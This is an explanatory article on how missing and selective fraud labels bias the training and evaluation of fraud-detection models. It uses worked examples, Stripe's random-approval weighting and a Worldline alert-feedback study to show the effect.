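# Fraud-detection models trained only on caught fraud

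## Where fraud labels come from and which frauds never get one

Fraud detection means finding the few dishonest payments or insurance claims among many honest ones. Banks, card networks, online shops and insurers do much of this work with statistical models. A model takes what the firm knows about a case (the amount, the merchant, the device, the customer's history) and returns a score, which the firm uses to approve the case, block it or send it to an analyst. Developers train the model on past cases, each with a label that marks it as fraud or honest, by adjusting the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible.

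A fraud is labeled as fraud only if somebody noticed, reported or confirmed it. A fraud that everyone missed usually appears in the data as an honest case. A model trained on this data becomes good at finding the frauds that people were already finding. How much this matters depends on what the missed frauds look like, which nobody can learn from the same data.

A fraud model is usually judged by its precision, the share of flagged cases that are fraud, and its recall, the share of all fraud that it flags. Wickramanayake, Kapugama Geeganage and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* that a push for higher recall tends to bring more false alarms, which take up investigators' time and annoy cardholders. A firm can measure precision by investigating the flagged cases, but it can't measure recall over all fraud because it doesn't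 know how many frauds there were. The recall that firms report is the share of labelled frauds that the model flags. Reported fraud rates have the same problem. In the data sets that Wickramanayake and colleagues surveyed, the share of payments labelled as fraud ranged from 0.004% to 1.84%, which leaves out any fraud that nobody labelled.

### One stolen card and one false claim

Suppose a criminal takes a card number from a data breach and orders goods online. *Fraud Type Decomposition and the Observation-Mechanism Taxonomy* (Dhama, 2026) describes such a payment, using invented numbers. The order comes from a new device and has a shipping address that differs from the billing address, and the fraud model scores its risk at 85 out of 100. Payments like it have a 35% chance of being declined. If this one goes through, nothing in the data yet marks it as fraud. A couple of weeks later the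 cardholder sees an unfamiliar charge on the statement and rings the issuer, the bank that issued the card. The issuer reverses the payment, which is called a chargeback. The chargeback becomes a fraud label once its record reaches the people who train the model. Payments without a chargeback are labelled honest by default.

Some firms have staff review complaints before labeling a payment. *Credit card fraud detection through parenclitic network analysis* (2017) uses card payments from 2011 and 2012 at the Spanish bank BBVA, where legal staff classified payments as legal or illegal based on customers' complaints and the output of the bank's fraud algorithm. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) describes data from a payment company whose investigators set the label after consulting the cardholder. Human review removes some errors but does little to uncover fraud that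 was missed. BBVA's customers made about 15 million card operations a month, so the staff can hardly have examined many payments that neither the algorithm nor a customer had flagged.

Suppose a driver has a minor collision and adds an old dent to the insurance claim. A claims handler compares the claim with the policy, the photographs and the garage's estimate. If nothing looks odd, the insurer pays, and the claim enters the training data as honest. If something does look odd, the handler may pass the file to an investigator, who may find proof. Often, though, the driver drops the dent from the claim or the insurer settles for a smaller sum before anyone proves fraud, and nobody labels the claim as fraud. Card fraud can come to light when the cardholder sees the charge on a statement, but here the claimant is the offender, so the insurer learns of the loss only by looking for it. The probability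 that a fraudulent case is recorded as honest is called the omission error, and for claims no later complaint reduces it.

Both ways of getting fraud labels produce selective labels, which exist only for cases that an earlier decision allowed someone to observe. The standard example, in *The Selective Labels Problem*, is bail. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge released that defendant, so the known outcomes are not a random sample of all defendants. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for judging a new system come from the decision system that one wants to improve. The selection runs in opposite directions for cards and claims, since a bank finds out about the payments it lets through, whereas an insurer finds out about the claims it stops to examine.

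### Four ways a card label fails

When a bank declines a payment, nobody learns whether it was fraud, since the cardholder has nothing to dispute. Firms can leave declined payments out of the training data, which removes many of the most blatant frauds, or they can count them as fraud. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes the second choice as common practice and warns that it turns the old model's false alarms into the new model's examples of fraud. In the paper's simulation, the gap in false-alarm rates between groups of customers tended to widen as such errors accumulated, even after a correction meant to close it. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) is stricter, treating a blocked payment as only a suspicion that cannot serve as a labelled case. To get labels for payments it would otherwise block, a firm can approve a share of payments whatever their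 score and weight the results by propensity, the probability that a given case is let through. The payments company Stripe has done this, though the method lets through some fraud that the firm could have stopped.

Fraud can also go unlabeled because nobody reports it. Alashwali, Mysuru Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud*, surveyed 150 American victims. Half had found the fraud by reading a card or account statement, 34.7% through an alert from the bank or card issuer, and 86% had reported it. Almost all of the remaining 21 said the bank had found the fraud before they did. But the survey recruited people who knew they had been defrauded, so it excluded anyone who never noticed, for example, a nine-dollar charge. Reporting habits also differ between countries and kinds of payment. The paper cites work on mobile-payment fraud in Pakistan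 in which 49% of victims reported nothing.

Unreported fraud makes the system that missed it look more accurate than it is. *Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) tested a check called Daredevil, which asks customers to verify their payment method, on 12,474 suspicious transactions in a large app. Daredevil passed 7,612 of them, and 12 of those led to chargebacks. The paper reports this as a false negative rate of 0.16%, while acknowledging that some victims may not have reported the fraud. But 0.16% is the share of passed payments that led to chargebacks, whereas a false negative rate is the share of all frauds that a check misses. Calculating that rate would also require knowing how many of the 4,862 blocked payments were fraud, and the app did not share its data on wrongly blocked customers. The trial therefore shows that few approved payments were disputed, but not what share of fraud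 Daredevil caught (its recall).

Reports of fraud may also arrive late. According to Dhama, chargebacks for stolen cards typically take 30 to 120 days, a delay known as verification latency. A model trained today therefore lacks the labels for much of the latest fraud. This matters because the mix of cases changes over time, and so does the relation between a case's features and the chance that it is fraud. These changes are called concept drift, and offenders cause some of them. When Britain introduced chip cards, for example, card criminals moved to less protected kinds of payment.

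Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past data alone cannot guarantee how much fraud there is among automatically approved payments still awaiting labels. Two worlds could match on every payment, score and label received so far, yet the approved payments still awaiting labels could all be honest in one and all be fraudulent in the other. Any rule that approves some payments automatically based on that data would act identically in both worlds, so no guarantee based on the data alone could hold in both. The proof is short and the result unsurprising, but it shows that a firm must state its assumptions. Deng's own method uses random audits, which check cases chosen by chance whatever their score. It takes the error rate in completed audits, adds a margin for sampling error and an allowance that grows with the average age of that evidence, and permits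 automatic approval only if the total stays below a set limit. The firm must declare beforehand how fast the allowance grows, and cannot derive that rate from the scores.

Finally, a fraud report may be wrong. A cardholder may forget a purchase and dispute it, or an issuer may file a real theft under the wrong code. Some cardholders buy something, keep it and falsely deny having bought it, which the industry calls friendly fraud or first-party fraud. Visa, in an undated report, puts first-party fraud at 21% of merchants' chargebacks, but it has an interest in the figure because it offers a tool for contesting such disputes. If the figure is roughly right and these disputes enter the training data as fraud, many of a merchant's fraud examples are purchases that the real cardholder made.

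Declines, silence and delay each remove a share of what the previous step left, so the losses multiply. Dhama illustrates this with card theft. Say 60% of the fraudulent payments get past the decline, victims report 75% of those, and 85% of the reports arrive in time for training. Then

0.60 × 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.38,

and the training data hold 38% of the frauds, before any subtraction for wrong reports. These are assumed values in a single-author preprint of May 2026 which, by its own statement, contains no empirical validation. Elsewhere in the same preprint the card-theft share comes out at 44% and at 50%, because the examples assume other values. A companion preprint by the same author, who works at Mastercard, is gloomier. There Dhama (2026), in *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks*, starts from 10,000 hypothetical frauds in a million payments. Declines take out 4,000, another 2,000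 go unreported, 1,500 reports come too late and about 200 labels are wrong, which leaves some 2,300 correctly labelled frauds and an apparent fraud rate of roughly a quarter of the true one. Nobody should quote any of these percentages as a measurement. The arithmetic is sound all the same: three steps that each work fairly well can still lose more than half of the cases.

### Five classes of fraud, by how the label arises

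Stolen-card fraud is relatively easy to label, because the victim had no part in the scheme and can spot the charge on a statement. Dhama sorts more than 30 industry-recognised types of payment fraud into five classes according to who creates the label and when.

| Class | Who commits it | Where the label comes from | Share of labels observed (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card theft and account takeover | An outsider | The victim's dispute | 50% |
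| Friendly fraud and refund abuse | The cardholder | The offender's own false dispute | 33% |
| Bust-out and synthetic identity | An invented or long-prepared customer | The lender writing off the debt | 2% |
| Merchant fraud, such as laundering payments through a sham shop | The merchant | Monitoring by the merchant's bank | 7% |
| Scams in which the victim sends the money | An outsider who deceives the victim | The victim's report, if it comes | None given |

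Friendly fraud is unusual because the customer makes a genuine payment and then commits the fraud by disputing it, and that dispute also produces the fraud label. Dhama calculates an expected gain of $325 from falsely disputing a $500 purchase, given an 85% chance of getting the money back and a 5% chance of a $2,000 penalty. A model trained with these chargebacks as fraud labels will treat ordinary purchases by ordinary customers as suspicious.

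In Dhama's example of a bust-out, a ring invents a person, obtains a card with a $2,000 limit, makes small purchases for six months and pays every bill, until the issuer raises the limit to $15,000. The ring then spends all of it within 72 hours and disappears. The account gets its label another 120 days later, when the issuer writes off the debt. During the first six months there is no fraudulent payment to label, so better reporting would not help. Dhama proves that during this phase no model looking at single accounts can do better than chance, and that a bank has to look for links between accounts. The proof assumes that the ring's accounts copy honest customers perfectly, and he concedes that real ones may behave slightly differently.

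Scams raise a similar problem at the moment of payment. A romance scam victim sends the money from their own phone, at home, at a normal hour. Dhama assumes that about a quarter of these victims report the scam, and that the rest don't because they are ashamed or haven't understood what happened. His figures for how little the payment data show are also estimates.

The claim that there are exactly five classes rests on going through the industry's list and asserting that no other combinations occur, so the classes are better treated as a useful way to sort frauds than as a proven result. Sorting them this way shows that the chance of a label varies enormously with the kind of fraud, which a single figure such as 38% hides. The kinds with the fewest labels include those whose offenders tried hardest to look normal.

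### Crude and subtle fraud: a worked example

Suppose that out of 1,000 frauds, 800 are crude enough that existing checks usually catch them, and 200 are subtle. If the checks catch 90% of the crude frauds and 10% of the subtle ones, the labels will include 720 crude frauds and 20 subtle ones. Subtle frauds would then make up 20% of all frauds but only 2.7% of the 740 labeled ones.

A developer now trains a new model on these labels. The model flags 95% of crude frauds and 5% of subtle ones, whether or not the old checks had caught them. On the labeled frauds, it finds 684 of the 720 crude ones and 1 of the 20 subtle ones, so its measured recall is 685 out of 740, or 92.6%. Among all 1,000 frauds, it flags 760 crude ones and 10 subtle ones, so its actual recall is 77%.

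If the old checks had instead caught both kinds of fraud at the same rate, 74%, they would still have produced 740 labels and left the same number of frauds unlabeled.

| | In truth | Labels, if checks catch 90% of crude and 10% of subtle | Labels, if checks catch 74% of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude frauds | 800 | 720 | 592 |
| Subtle frauds | 200 | 20 | 148 |
| All frauds | 1,000 | 740 | 740 |
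| Subtle share | 20% | 2.7% | 20% |
| Flagged by the new model | 770 | 685 | about 570 |
| Recall | 77% | 92.6% | 77% |

Measured recall now equals true recall, although 260 frauds still have no label. So missing labels cause the harm only when detection depends on the kind of fraud.

The size of the error has a simple form. Write c for the old checks' catch rate on a given kind of fraud and m for the new model's. Then

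measured recall = true recall + Cov(c, m) / mean(c),

where the covariance runs over all frauds and is positive when the two systems are good at the same things. In the first scenario the average of c × m is 0.685, the averages of c and m are 0.74 and 0.77, and the covariance is 0.685 − 0.74 × 0.77 = 0.115. Dividing by 0.74 gives 0.156, the distance from 77% to 92.6%. The term vanishes if the old checks treat all kinds alike, and also if the new model does. Unfortunately a model trained on the old checks' catches will tend to share their strengths.

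It can also make a developer choose the wrong model. A rival model that flags 85% of crude frauds and 60% of subtle ones has a true recall of 80%, better than the first model's 77%. But on the labels it scores 84.3% against the first model's 92.6%, so it looks worse.

Even when labels go missing evenly, the developer has fewer examples to work with, and measured precision falls because a flagged fraud without a label counts as a false alarm. If the new model flags 770 honest payments along with its 770 frauds, its true precision is 50%, but at an even catch rate of 74%, precision measured from the labels would be only 37%. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes the same distinction for diagnoses. Random errors mean that a model needs more data and appears to perform worse without necessarily being worse, and the paper reserves the term "label bias" for systematic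 errors.

Positive-unlabelled learning methods train on confirmed frauds plus cases of unknown status, without treating the unknown ones as honest. They need some account of how the confirmed frauds were confirmed. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* covers situations where the chance of a label depends on the case itself, as when a sick person's visit to the doctor depends on money and on how bad the symptoms are. The correction uses the propensity, which here is the probability that a fraud with given features gets a label. In the example those probabilities are 90% and 10%, so anyone who knew them could divide 720 by 0.9 and 20 by 0.1 to recover the original 800 and 200 frauds.

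A fraud department does not know these figures and cannot work them out from its labels. A second firm might have 973 crude frauds and 27 subtle ones, and catch 74% of each. It would also end up with 720 crude labels and 20 subtle ones, but the new model's recall there really would be 92.6%. Because both firms have the same labelled frauds and get the same test result, the only way to tell them apart is to examine cases that their checks passed over.

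## Stripe: letting some suspicious payments through to learn what the filter blocks

Stripe handles online payments for other businesses and screens them for fraud. A model trained to predict chargebacks gives each payment a risk score, and Stripe blocks payments that score too high. Michael Manapat, then a manager at Stripe, gave a conference talk in 2018 called *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. He described what happened when the company trained a second model after the first had been blocking payments for a year.

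### Why the second model was worse

At the end of 2013, Stripe trained a model on payments from January to September and tested it on payments from October. It left out November and December to give late chargebacks time to arrive. The test went well, and according to Manapat, the company then began blocking every payment that scored above 50 out of 100.

A year later the team repeated the procedure with the dates moved forward a year. The features, algorithm and amount of data were the same, but the new model did much worse in the test, and then did badly on live payments too.

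During 2014 the first model stopped the frauds it recognised before any cardholder could dispute them. Those payments had no outcome, so the second model had to learn from the frauds that the first had missed. Manapat agrees that fraudsters also change their behaviour, but he says that this was not the reason for such a large fall. In the abstract of an earlier talk with the same title, he calls the missed frauds the "residual fraud". His colleague Leela Senthil Nathan described the same problem in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, saying that models trained only on unblocked payments would "forget" how to detect the fraud that Stripe was blocking.

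In the earlier example of 800 crude and 200 subtle frauds, suppose the first model blocks 95% of the crude frauds and 5% of the subtle ones, so 40 crude frauds and 190 subtle ones get through. Even if cardholders report every one of them, crude frauds make up only 17% of the fraud labels, although they are 80% of the attempts. Stripe's checks prevented fraud from being labeled, which left too little crude fraud in the data, whereas checks that produce the labels leave too little subtle fraud. A new model trained on Stripe's remaining data may be poor at catching crude fraud and let it through once it replaces the old model.

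Manapat gives no figures for the fall and describes no experiment that separates the missing labels from adaptation. The October 2014 test contained only frauds that the first model had missed, which were presumably harder to spot, so part of the poor test result would have appeared even if the second model had been as good as the first. The bad results on live payments are better evidence that the model itself was worse, though he doesn't say how Stripe measured them. His explanation is plausible, since blocking payments was bound to remove their labels, but nobody outside Stripe can check how much of the fall it accounts for.

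### Approving a random 5%

To train and test a new model properly, Stripe needed to know how the blocked payments would have turned out. Manapat's simplest remedy is to approve a few of them at random. Each payment that scores above 50 has a 5% chance of approval. Stripe then waits to see which of the approved payments lead to chargebacks. Each approved payment represents 20 like it, so it gets a weight of 20 in every later calculation. Payments that score below 50 all go through as before and get a weight of 1.

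Manapat works this through for a million payments, using invented numbers.

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Approved | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Approved and later charged back | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Weight of each | 1 | 20 |
| Estimated frauds | 10,000 | 80,000 |

Of the 5,000 high-scoring payments that went through, 4,000 were fraud, so the filter's precision is about 80%. The estimated total is 90,000 frauds, of which the filter would normally catch 80,000 and miss 10,000, so its recall is 80,000/90,000, or 89%. Without the weights, recall would come out at 29%, because only 4,000 of the 14,000 observed frauds were high-scoring.

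The next model trains on the approved payments with the same weights, so one high-scoring fraud counts as much as 20 low-scoring ones. The developers also use the weights to test the model. They can test any number of candidate models on the same records, whereas an ordinary A/B test compares two models by giving each a share of the live payments. Manapat took the idea from a paper on online advertising by researchers at Microsoft and Facebook. Advertising firms have a similar problem because they can only observe clicks on the adverts they show.

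The random sample can also help separate the two explanations for the second model's failure. If the payments the old model would have blocked are still mostly fraud, offenders are still using the methods it learned to recognise. Ordinary training data can't show this, because an abandoned method and a fully blocked one look the same in it.

### Fewer approvals at the highest scores

Manapat argues that a flat 5% approval rate wastes money because it treats a payment that scores 51 like one that scores 100. If the model is any good, a score of 100 almost certainly means fraud, and approving the payment mostly confirms what Stripe already believed. Scores near the threshold leave much more doubt. Manapat therefore lets the propensity fall as the score rises, so that Stripe approves many payments at 51, fewer at 60, and perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at 100.

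The weight of each approved payment is now 1 divided by its own propensity, a method known as inverse-propensity weighting. A payment that had a 20% chance of approval counts as five. Manapat's small example leaves four payments with known outcomes. (A fifth, with a score of 55 and a 30% chance of approval, stayed blocked and drops out.)

| Score | Chance of approval | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
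| 10 | 100% | Honest | 1 |
| 45 | 100% | Fraud | 1 |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | Honest | 4 |
| 65 | 20% | Fraud | 5 |

The payments above 50 have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so precision is 5/9, or 0.56. All the fraud has a total weight of 6, of which 5 is above the threshold, so recall is 5/6, or 0.83.

Suppose a shop complains that Stripe is turning away its regular customers and asks for a higher threshold. Stripe can estimate the effect from the same four records. With a threshold of 62, the honest payment of weight 4 would go through, precision would rise to 1 and recall would stay at 5/6. If Stripe lowered the threshold to 40 instead, it would catch all the fraud, and precision would be 6/10. Four payments are far too few to rely on, but the calculation is the same for tens of millions.

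### What the information costs

To learn this, Stripe accepts fraud that it could have stopped. Manapat imagines a risk team with a budget of $10,000 a month for these losses. In his example of a million payments, the flat 5% approval rate lets through 4,000 frauds. At $100 each, they would cost $400,000. An approval rate of 0.1% would let through about 80 frauds and cost $8,000, which fits the budget.

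Letting through fewer payments makes the recall estimate less certain. At 5%, random variation puts the estimate between 88.6% and 89.2% in 95 samples out of 100. At 0.1%, the range is about 86% to 91%. Manapat suggests finding such ranges by bootstrapping, which means drawing payments at random from the records, with repeats allowed, and recalculating precision and recall. Doing this perhaps 1,000 times shows how much the results vary.

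In his example 9% of payments are fraudulent, but Stripe's *How we built it* puts real fraud at about 1 in 1,000 payments. At that rate a million payments would contain about 1,000 frauds. If the filter caught 890 of them, approving 5% of blocked payments would let through about 45 frauds, and the firm could estimate recall at roughly 85% to 91%. Approving 0.1% would let through less than one, and the firm would learn almost nothing. Stripe can collect a useful sample quickly because it handles billions of payments, but a small shop that runs its own filter can't.

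According to the same article, Stripe wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. If both rounded figures describe the same payments, Stripe blocks about as many legitimate payments as there are frauds in total, and at most about half of the payments it blocks are fraudulent. Many of the random approvals would then be legitimate sales that a shop would otherwise have lost, which offsets part of the cost.

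Lowering the propensity at high scores makes the estimate of total fraud less precise, which Manapat's budget argument leaves out. Suppose that of the 80,000 frauds above the threshold, half score just over 50 and half score close to 100. Approving 0.1% of both groups lets through 80 frauds, and the typical error in the estimated number of caught frauds is about 9,000. Approving 0.19% of the lower group and 0.01% of the upper group also lets through 80 frauds, but the typical error rises to about 20,500 because the estimate for the upper group rests on about four payments. A flat rate is therefore better for estimating total fraud by simple weighting, though the falling curve helps a firm decide where to put its threshold.

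Stripe ran into this difficulty when it first plotted precision and recall over a moving 90-day window, and the lines jumped about. Manapat traced the jumps to single payments with enormous weights. A payment approved with a 1 in 10,000 chance counts as 10,000 payments while it remains in the window. In his example of a million payments, one legitimate payment of that kind would lower the estimated precision from 80% to 73%.

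The error ranges assume that payments are independent, but a fraudster whose card fails will often try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being approved, someone who tries ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one payment through. The records would also contain up to ten attempted frauds where, without the filter, there might have been one purchase. Manapat's solution is to choose at random once per checkout session whether to approve or block every attempt in it.

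Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale* describes asking doubtful customers to confirm their identity with their bank as one of several responses to risk, and Stripe chooses among them by estimating the profit from each. This check might spare a firm the cost of letting suspicious payments through, but it changes the outcome the firm wants to observe. Payments that pass the check rarely lead to fraud disputes, and at many American banks a large share of customers never complete it, so failing it is weak evidence of fraud.

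### Frauds that no approval will reveal

Manapat's method still treats a chargeback as the truth about whether a payment was fraud. When victims stay silent, the weights multiply an incomplete count. Suppose cardholders report 90% of the frauds that score above 50 but only 50% of those that score below. The 80,000 estimated frauds above the threshold then stand for about 88,900 real ones, and the 10,000 below it stand for 20,000. True recall is

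88,900 / (88,900 + 20,000) = 0.82,

so the filter misses twice as many frauds as the estimate suggests. As with the crude and subtle frauds earlier, the error arises only because the two rates differ. Such a difference is likely, since a model trained on chargebacks learns to give high scores to the kinds of fraud that people report.

Friendly fraud can instead make the recall estimate too low. The customer uses their own device and usual address, so the payment probably scores low. If 2,000 of the 10,000 chargebacks below the threshold were friendly fraud, the filter would have missed only 8,000 stolen-card frauds, and its recall on stolen-card fraud would be 91%.

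A payment that Stripe approves may still not go through. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, Emily Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI, says the bank that issued the card also has to accept the payment. If the bank declines it, Stripe still doesn't learn what would have happened. A weight of 20 is therefore right only for payments that the bank would accept, and the estimate covers only those payments.

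Random approval puts examples of the frauds that the filter recognises back into the data. It provides no new information about unreported frauds that score below 50, because Stripe already approves all of those. They are counted as honest payments with a weight of 1, and they cannot be detected from the resulting precision or recall.

The method fails when the chance of observing fraud is zero. Dhama applies this to the months before a bust-out, when the ring is still making honest purchases to build up credit. There is no fraud yet to report, so the weight would be 1 divided by 0. When probabilities are small but not zero, statisticians can cap the largest weights and accept some bias, but here there is no weight to cap. This result follows almost directly from Dhama's definition of the build-up period. Stripe could therefore approve every one of these purchases and still get no fraud label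 until the account defaulted.

In another of Dhama's invented cases, this happens with payments that are illegal from the start. A gambling site charges its customers through a sham electronics shop. The customers wanted to gamble, so they recognise the charge and never dispute it, and a label can come only from monitoring by merchants' banks. Dhama assumes that 12% of these banks could spot the scheme and that 35% of their findings arrive in time, which gives a 4.2% chance of a label. If a fraud filter flagged such a payment but let it through at random, the lack of a dispute would make it look like a legitimate sale that the filter was wrong to flag.

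### What Stripe's 97% was measured against

Stripe now uses more than chargebacks. *Optimizing payments at scale* lists separate predictions for whether the card is stolen, whether the payment will lead to a fraudulent dispute, whether the card network will issue an early warning, and whether Stripe believes the payment is fraudulent even if the bank is unlikely to dispute it. The last prediction needs labels from a source other than disputes.

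The same need arises with card testing. Criminals who buy stolen card numbers make tiny payments to find out which cards still work, often hidden among a large shop's ordinary sales. Some victims dispute these charges, but a dispute doesn't mark the payment as a card test. In an account of a wave of such attacks in 2022, Stripe said that the card networks provide no card-testing labels, so it had to develop its own. American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam* reports that Stripe bases these labels on model predictions, analyses of fraud patterns, information about new types of attack and manual reviews.

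In 2025 Stripe announced a Payments Foundation Model, a large model trained on tens of billions of transactions that it could reuse for many tasks. The model turns each payment, along with the recent history of the card, the device and the shop, into a list of numbers, so that similar payments get similar lists. Sands gives the example of 200 nearly identical requests, arriving about 40 seconds apart, that look harmless individually but stand out as a group.

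Stripe said that the new model raised its detection rate for card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64% "practically overnight". Sands gave the underlying figures as 59% before and 97% after, a relative increase of 64%. Stripe also said in the announcement that earlier models had cut card testing by 80% over two years. That figure measures a fall in the amount of card testing, so it can't be compared with a rise in the share detected.

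Neither Stripe's announcement nor Sands says what the 59% and 97% are percentages of. Calculating a detection rate requires a list of attacks, and Stripe does not say who compiled the list, what period it covers or how many attacks it contains. It's also unclear whether the rate is a share of whole attacks or of single payments. Stripe gives no false-alarm rate alongside the 97%, although a model can always catch more attacks by flagging more payments. The Stack, a technology news site, called the performance data Stripe released "limited".

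Sands said that before Stripe used the foundation model to block card testing, it ran the model internally to propose labels. Human experts checked these, and Stripe retrained its older model on the ones they confirmed. The older model then performed much better, which Sands attributed to more complete labels. The earlier labels had therefore probably missed many attacks, and any detection rate measured against them would have been too high.

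If Stripe used the new labels to calculate the 97%, the foundation model was tested partly on attacks that it had helped to find. The experts could reject its false alarms, but they would not find the attacks it missed by checking only what it proposed. Suppose the list held 100 attacks, of which the old model caught 59 and the new one 97, and everyone had missed another 50. The true rates would be 39% and 65%. The new model would still catch 64% more attacks than the old one, so the improvement could be real even if the 97% was far too high. The comparison would be less reliable if the new model had chosen most of the list, since the list might then omit attacks that only the old model could find.

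For some kinds of abuse, Stripe has no confirmed outcomes to test against. Sands mentions customers who sign up for free trials they never intend to pay for, which leaves no disputed payment. The foundation model labels these cases, and a language model then judges whether each label fits the payment and others like it. This can remove obvious labeling errors, but if both models miss the same kind of abuse, the check won't reveal it.

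Experts could get a better figure for card testing by examining payments chosen at random, including ones that no model had flagged. This would be slow because card tests are rare. Sands describes a few hundred test charges among hundreds of thousands of payments at a large retailer. If 1 payment in 1,000 were a card test, an expert would find only about ten in 10,000 payments.

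## A European card processor: learning from alerts and late complaints

Stripe's filter stops a suspicious payment before anyone can dispute it. Worldline, a European payment processor, runs its statistical model on payments that have already gone through, so victims can still dispute the ones it flags. Worldline therefore gets outcomes that Stripe had to obtain by letting through a random sample of payments it would otherwise have blocked. Most of these outcomes arrive late, though, and the model's alerts determine which ones arrive early. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues described this kind of system with Worldline's help and tested ways of training its model on more than 75 million payments.

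### A hundred cards a day

A payment request first has to pass basic checks of the PIN, the balance and the spending limit, which take a few milliseconds. It then has to pass blocking rules, which are if-then statements that investigators write by hand. The real rules are secret, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give a realistic example that denies internet payments on unsecured websites. Because a blocking rule denies a customer's payment immediately, investigators want rules that raise very few false alarms. Every payment that passes the rules goes through.

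The system then compares the payment with the card's history, such as the customer's average spending and the location of recent purchases. Investigators also write scoring rules. One might give a fraud score of 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after another on a different continent. These rules detect only fraud methods that investigators already know about. A classifier trained on labelled payments is supposed to find more complicated patterns. It estimates the probability that each payment is fraud. The riskiest payments become alerts.

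Investigators call cardholders whose payments triggered alerts and ask whether they made those payments. If a cardholder did not, the investigators block the card. They usually go through all the card's recent payments, so one call can produce several labels. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, in agreement with Worldline, assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. Their 2014–15 data contained about 185,000 payments a day, of which roughly 440 were fraudulent.

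All other payments wait for a complaint. If none arrives within a set number of days, the system records the payment as honest.

### How the model chooses its recent training data

The classifier trained on yesterday's labels ranks today's payments. Investigators check the cards at the top of the ranking, and their answers become the newest training data for tomorrow's classifier.

Suppose a new kind of fraud hits 50 cards a day, and the classifier puts only two of them among the 100 cards that investigators check daily. After a week, investigators have labelled 14 of the 350 cards. The other 336 get a fraud label only if their owners complain. If a familiar kind of fraud also hits 50 cards a day, but the classifier selects 30 of them for checking, investigators label 210 in the same week, so the classifier learns faster about the fraud it already recognises.

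Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured the delays in a working fraud-detection system. Only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within a day. Most blocks came within a week to ten days. This is faster than the 30 to 120 days that Dhama gives for chargebacks, presumably because a bank can block a card long before it finishes the paperwork. The figures cover only cards that were eventually blocked.

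About 70% of compromised cards had at least three more payments within a day of the first fraud, and about 70% were still unblocked after a day, so at least 40% must have been in both groups. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using the later payments to judge the earlier one. A single purchase abroad may look suspicious, but several more in the same place suggest that the customer is travelling. They trained one neural network on the payments before and after the one in question, and another only on the payments before it. The network that included later payments did better on a data set of over 30 million payments. Using it could move compromised cards up the investigators' list, but it wouldn't let them check more cards.

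### Two classifiers and their average

A developer can train on fresh labels from investigators, which cover only the cards that the model picked, or wait for labels on all the payments that went through. Fraud may have changed by then. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues treat the delayed labels as free of selection bias, which would be true only if every victim complained. Still, the delayed labels are much less affected by selection than the investigators' labels.

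The obvious solution is to train one classifier on everything. But the investigators' few answers then get lost among the delayed labels, which are far more numerous. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead trained one classifier on the last 15 days of investigators' answers and another on eight days of delayed labels, the newest of them a week old. They then averaged the two:

fraud score = ½ × (score from investigators' answers) + ½ × (score from delayed labels).

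With so many payments, only scores close to 1 reach the top of the list, so in practice a card gets an alert only when both classifiers give it a very high score. Each classifier is a random forest that combines the results of 100 decision trees. Each tree was trained on all the available frauds and a random selection of honest payments, so that honest payments didn't vastly outnumber the frauds.

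Worldline supplied two sets of online payments by European cardholders. One had 21.8 million payments from September 2013 to January 2014, of which 0.19% were fraud. The other had 54.8 million from August 2014 to May 2015, with 0.24% fraud. The researchers replayed the payments day by day. Each classifier chose its 100 cards and received their labels immediately, and the remaining labels arrived a week later.

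The main measure was card precision, the share of the 100 checked cards that had been used for fraud. A second measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen fraud gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest payment. Unlike card precision, which depends only on the top of the ranking, AUC depends on the whole ranking. For comparison, the researchers included a classifier that, unrealistically, had the labels of every payment from the past seven days.

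| Training data | Card precision, 2013 | Card precision, 2014–15 | AUC, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two classifiers | 35% | 37% | 0.94 |
| Investigators' answers only | 32% | 32% | 0.87 |
| Every label from the past week (unrealistic) | 25% | 30% | 0.96 |
| Both kinds of label pooled | 22% | 25% | 0.91 |
| Delayed labels only | 21% | 25% | 0.94 |

With the 2014–15 data, averaging two separate classifiers found 37 compromised cards in every 100 checks, compared with 25 for pooled training over the same 15 days. A second version, which used a separate forest for each day of delayed labels, showed a similar gap of 39 to 26.

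The classifier trained only on investigators' answers also beat the one that had every label from the past week. It had the advantage of covering 15 days instead of seven, but it still learned from far fewer payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that a classifier gets better at ranking the riskiest cards by learning from other risky cards. Millions of ordinary purchases do little to help it tell a real fraud from a convincing false alarm. However, the selective training data hurt its ranking further down the list, and it had the lowest AUC of the five over the whole ranking.

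Card precision excludes any fraud that doesn't make the list. The researchers calculated a normalised version, which divides the number of compromised cards found by the largest number that investigators could have found that day. If there were 50 compromised cards and investigators found 40 of them in 100 checks, card precision would be 40% and the normalised figure 80%. On the 2013 data, with labels arriving after 15 days, the averaged classifier's normalised figure was 40% at 100 checks a day and 48% at 300. When there are fewer compromised cards than checks, the normalised figure is recall among the day's recorded cases. Investigators would therefore probably still miss about half of the compromised cards on many days, even with three times as many checks.

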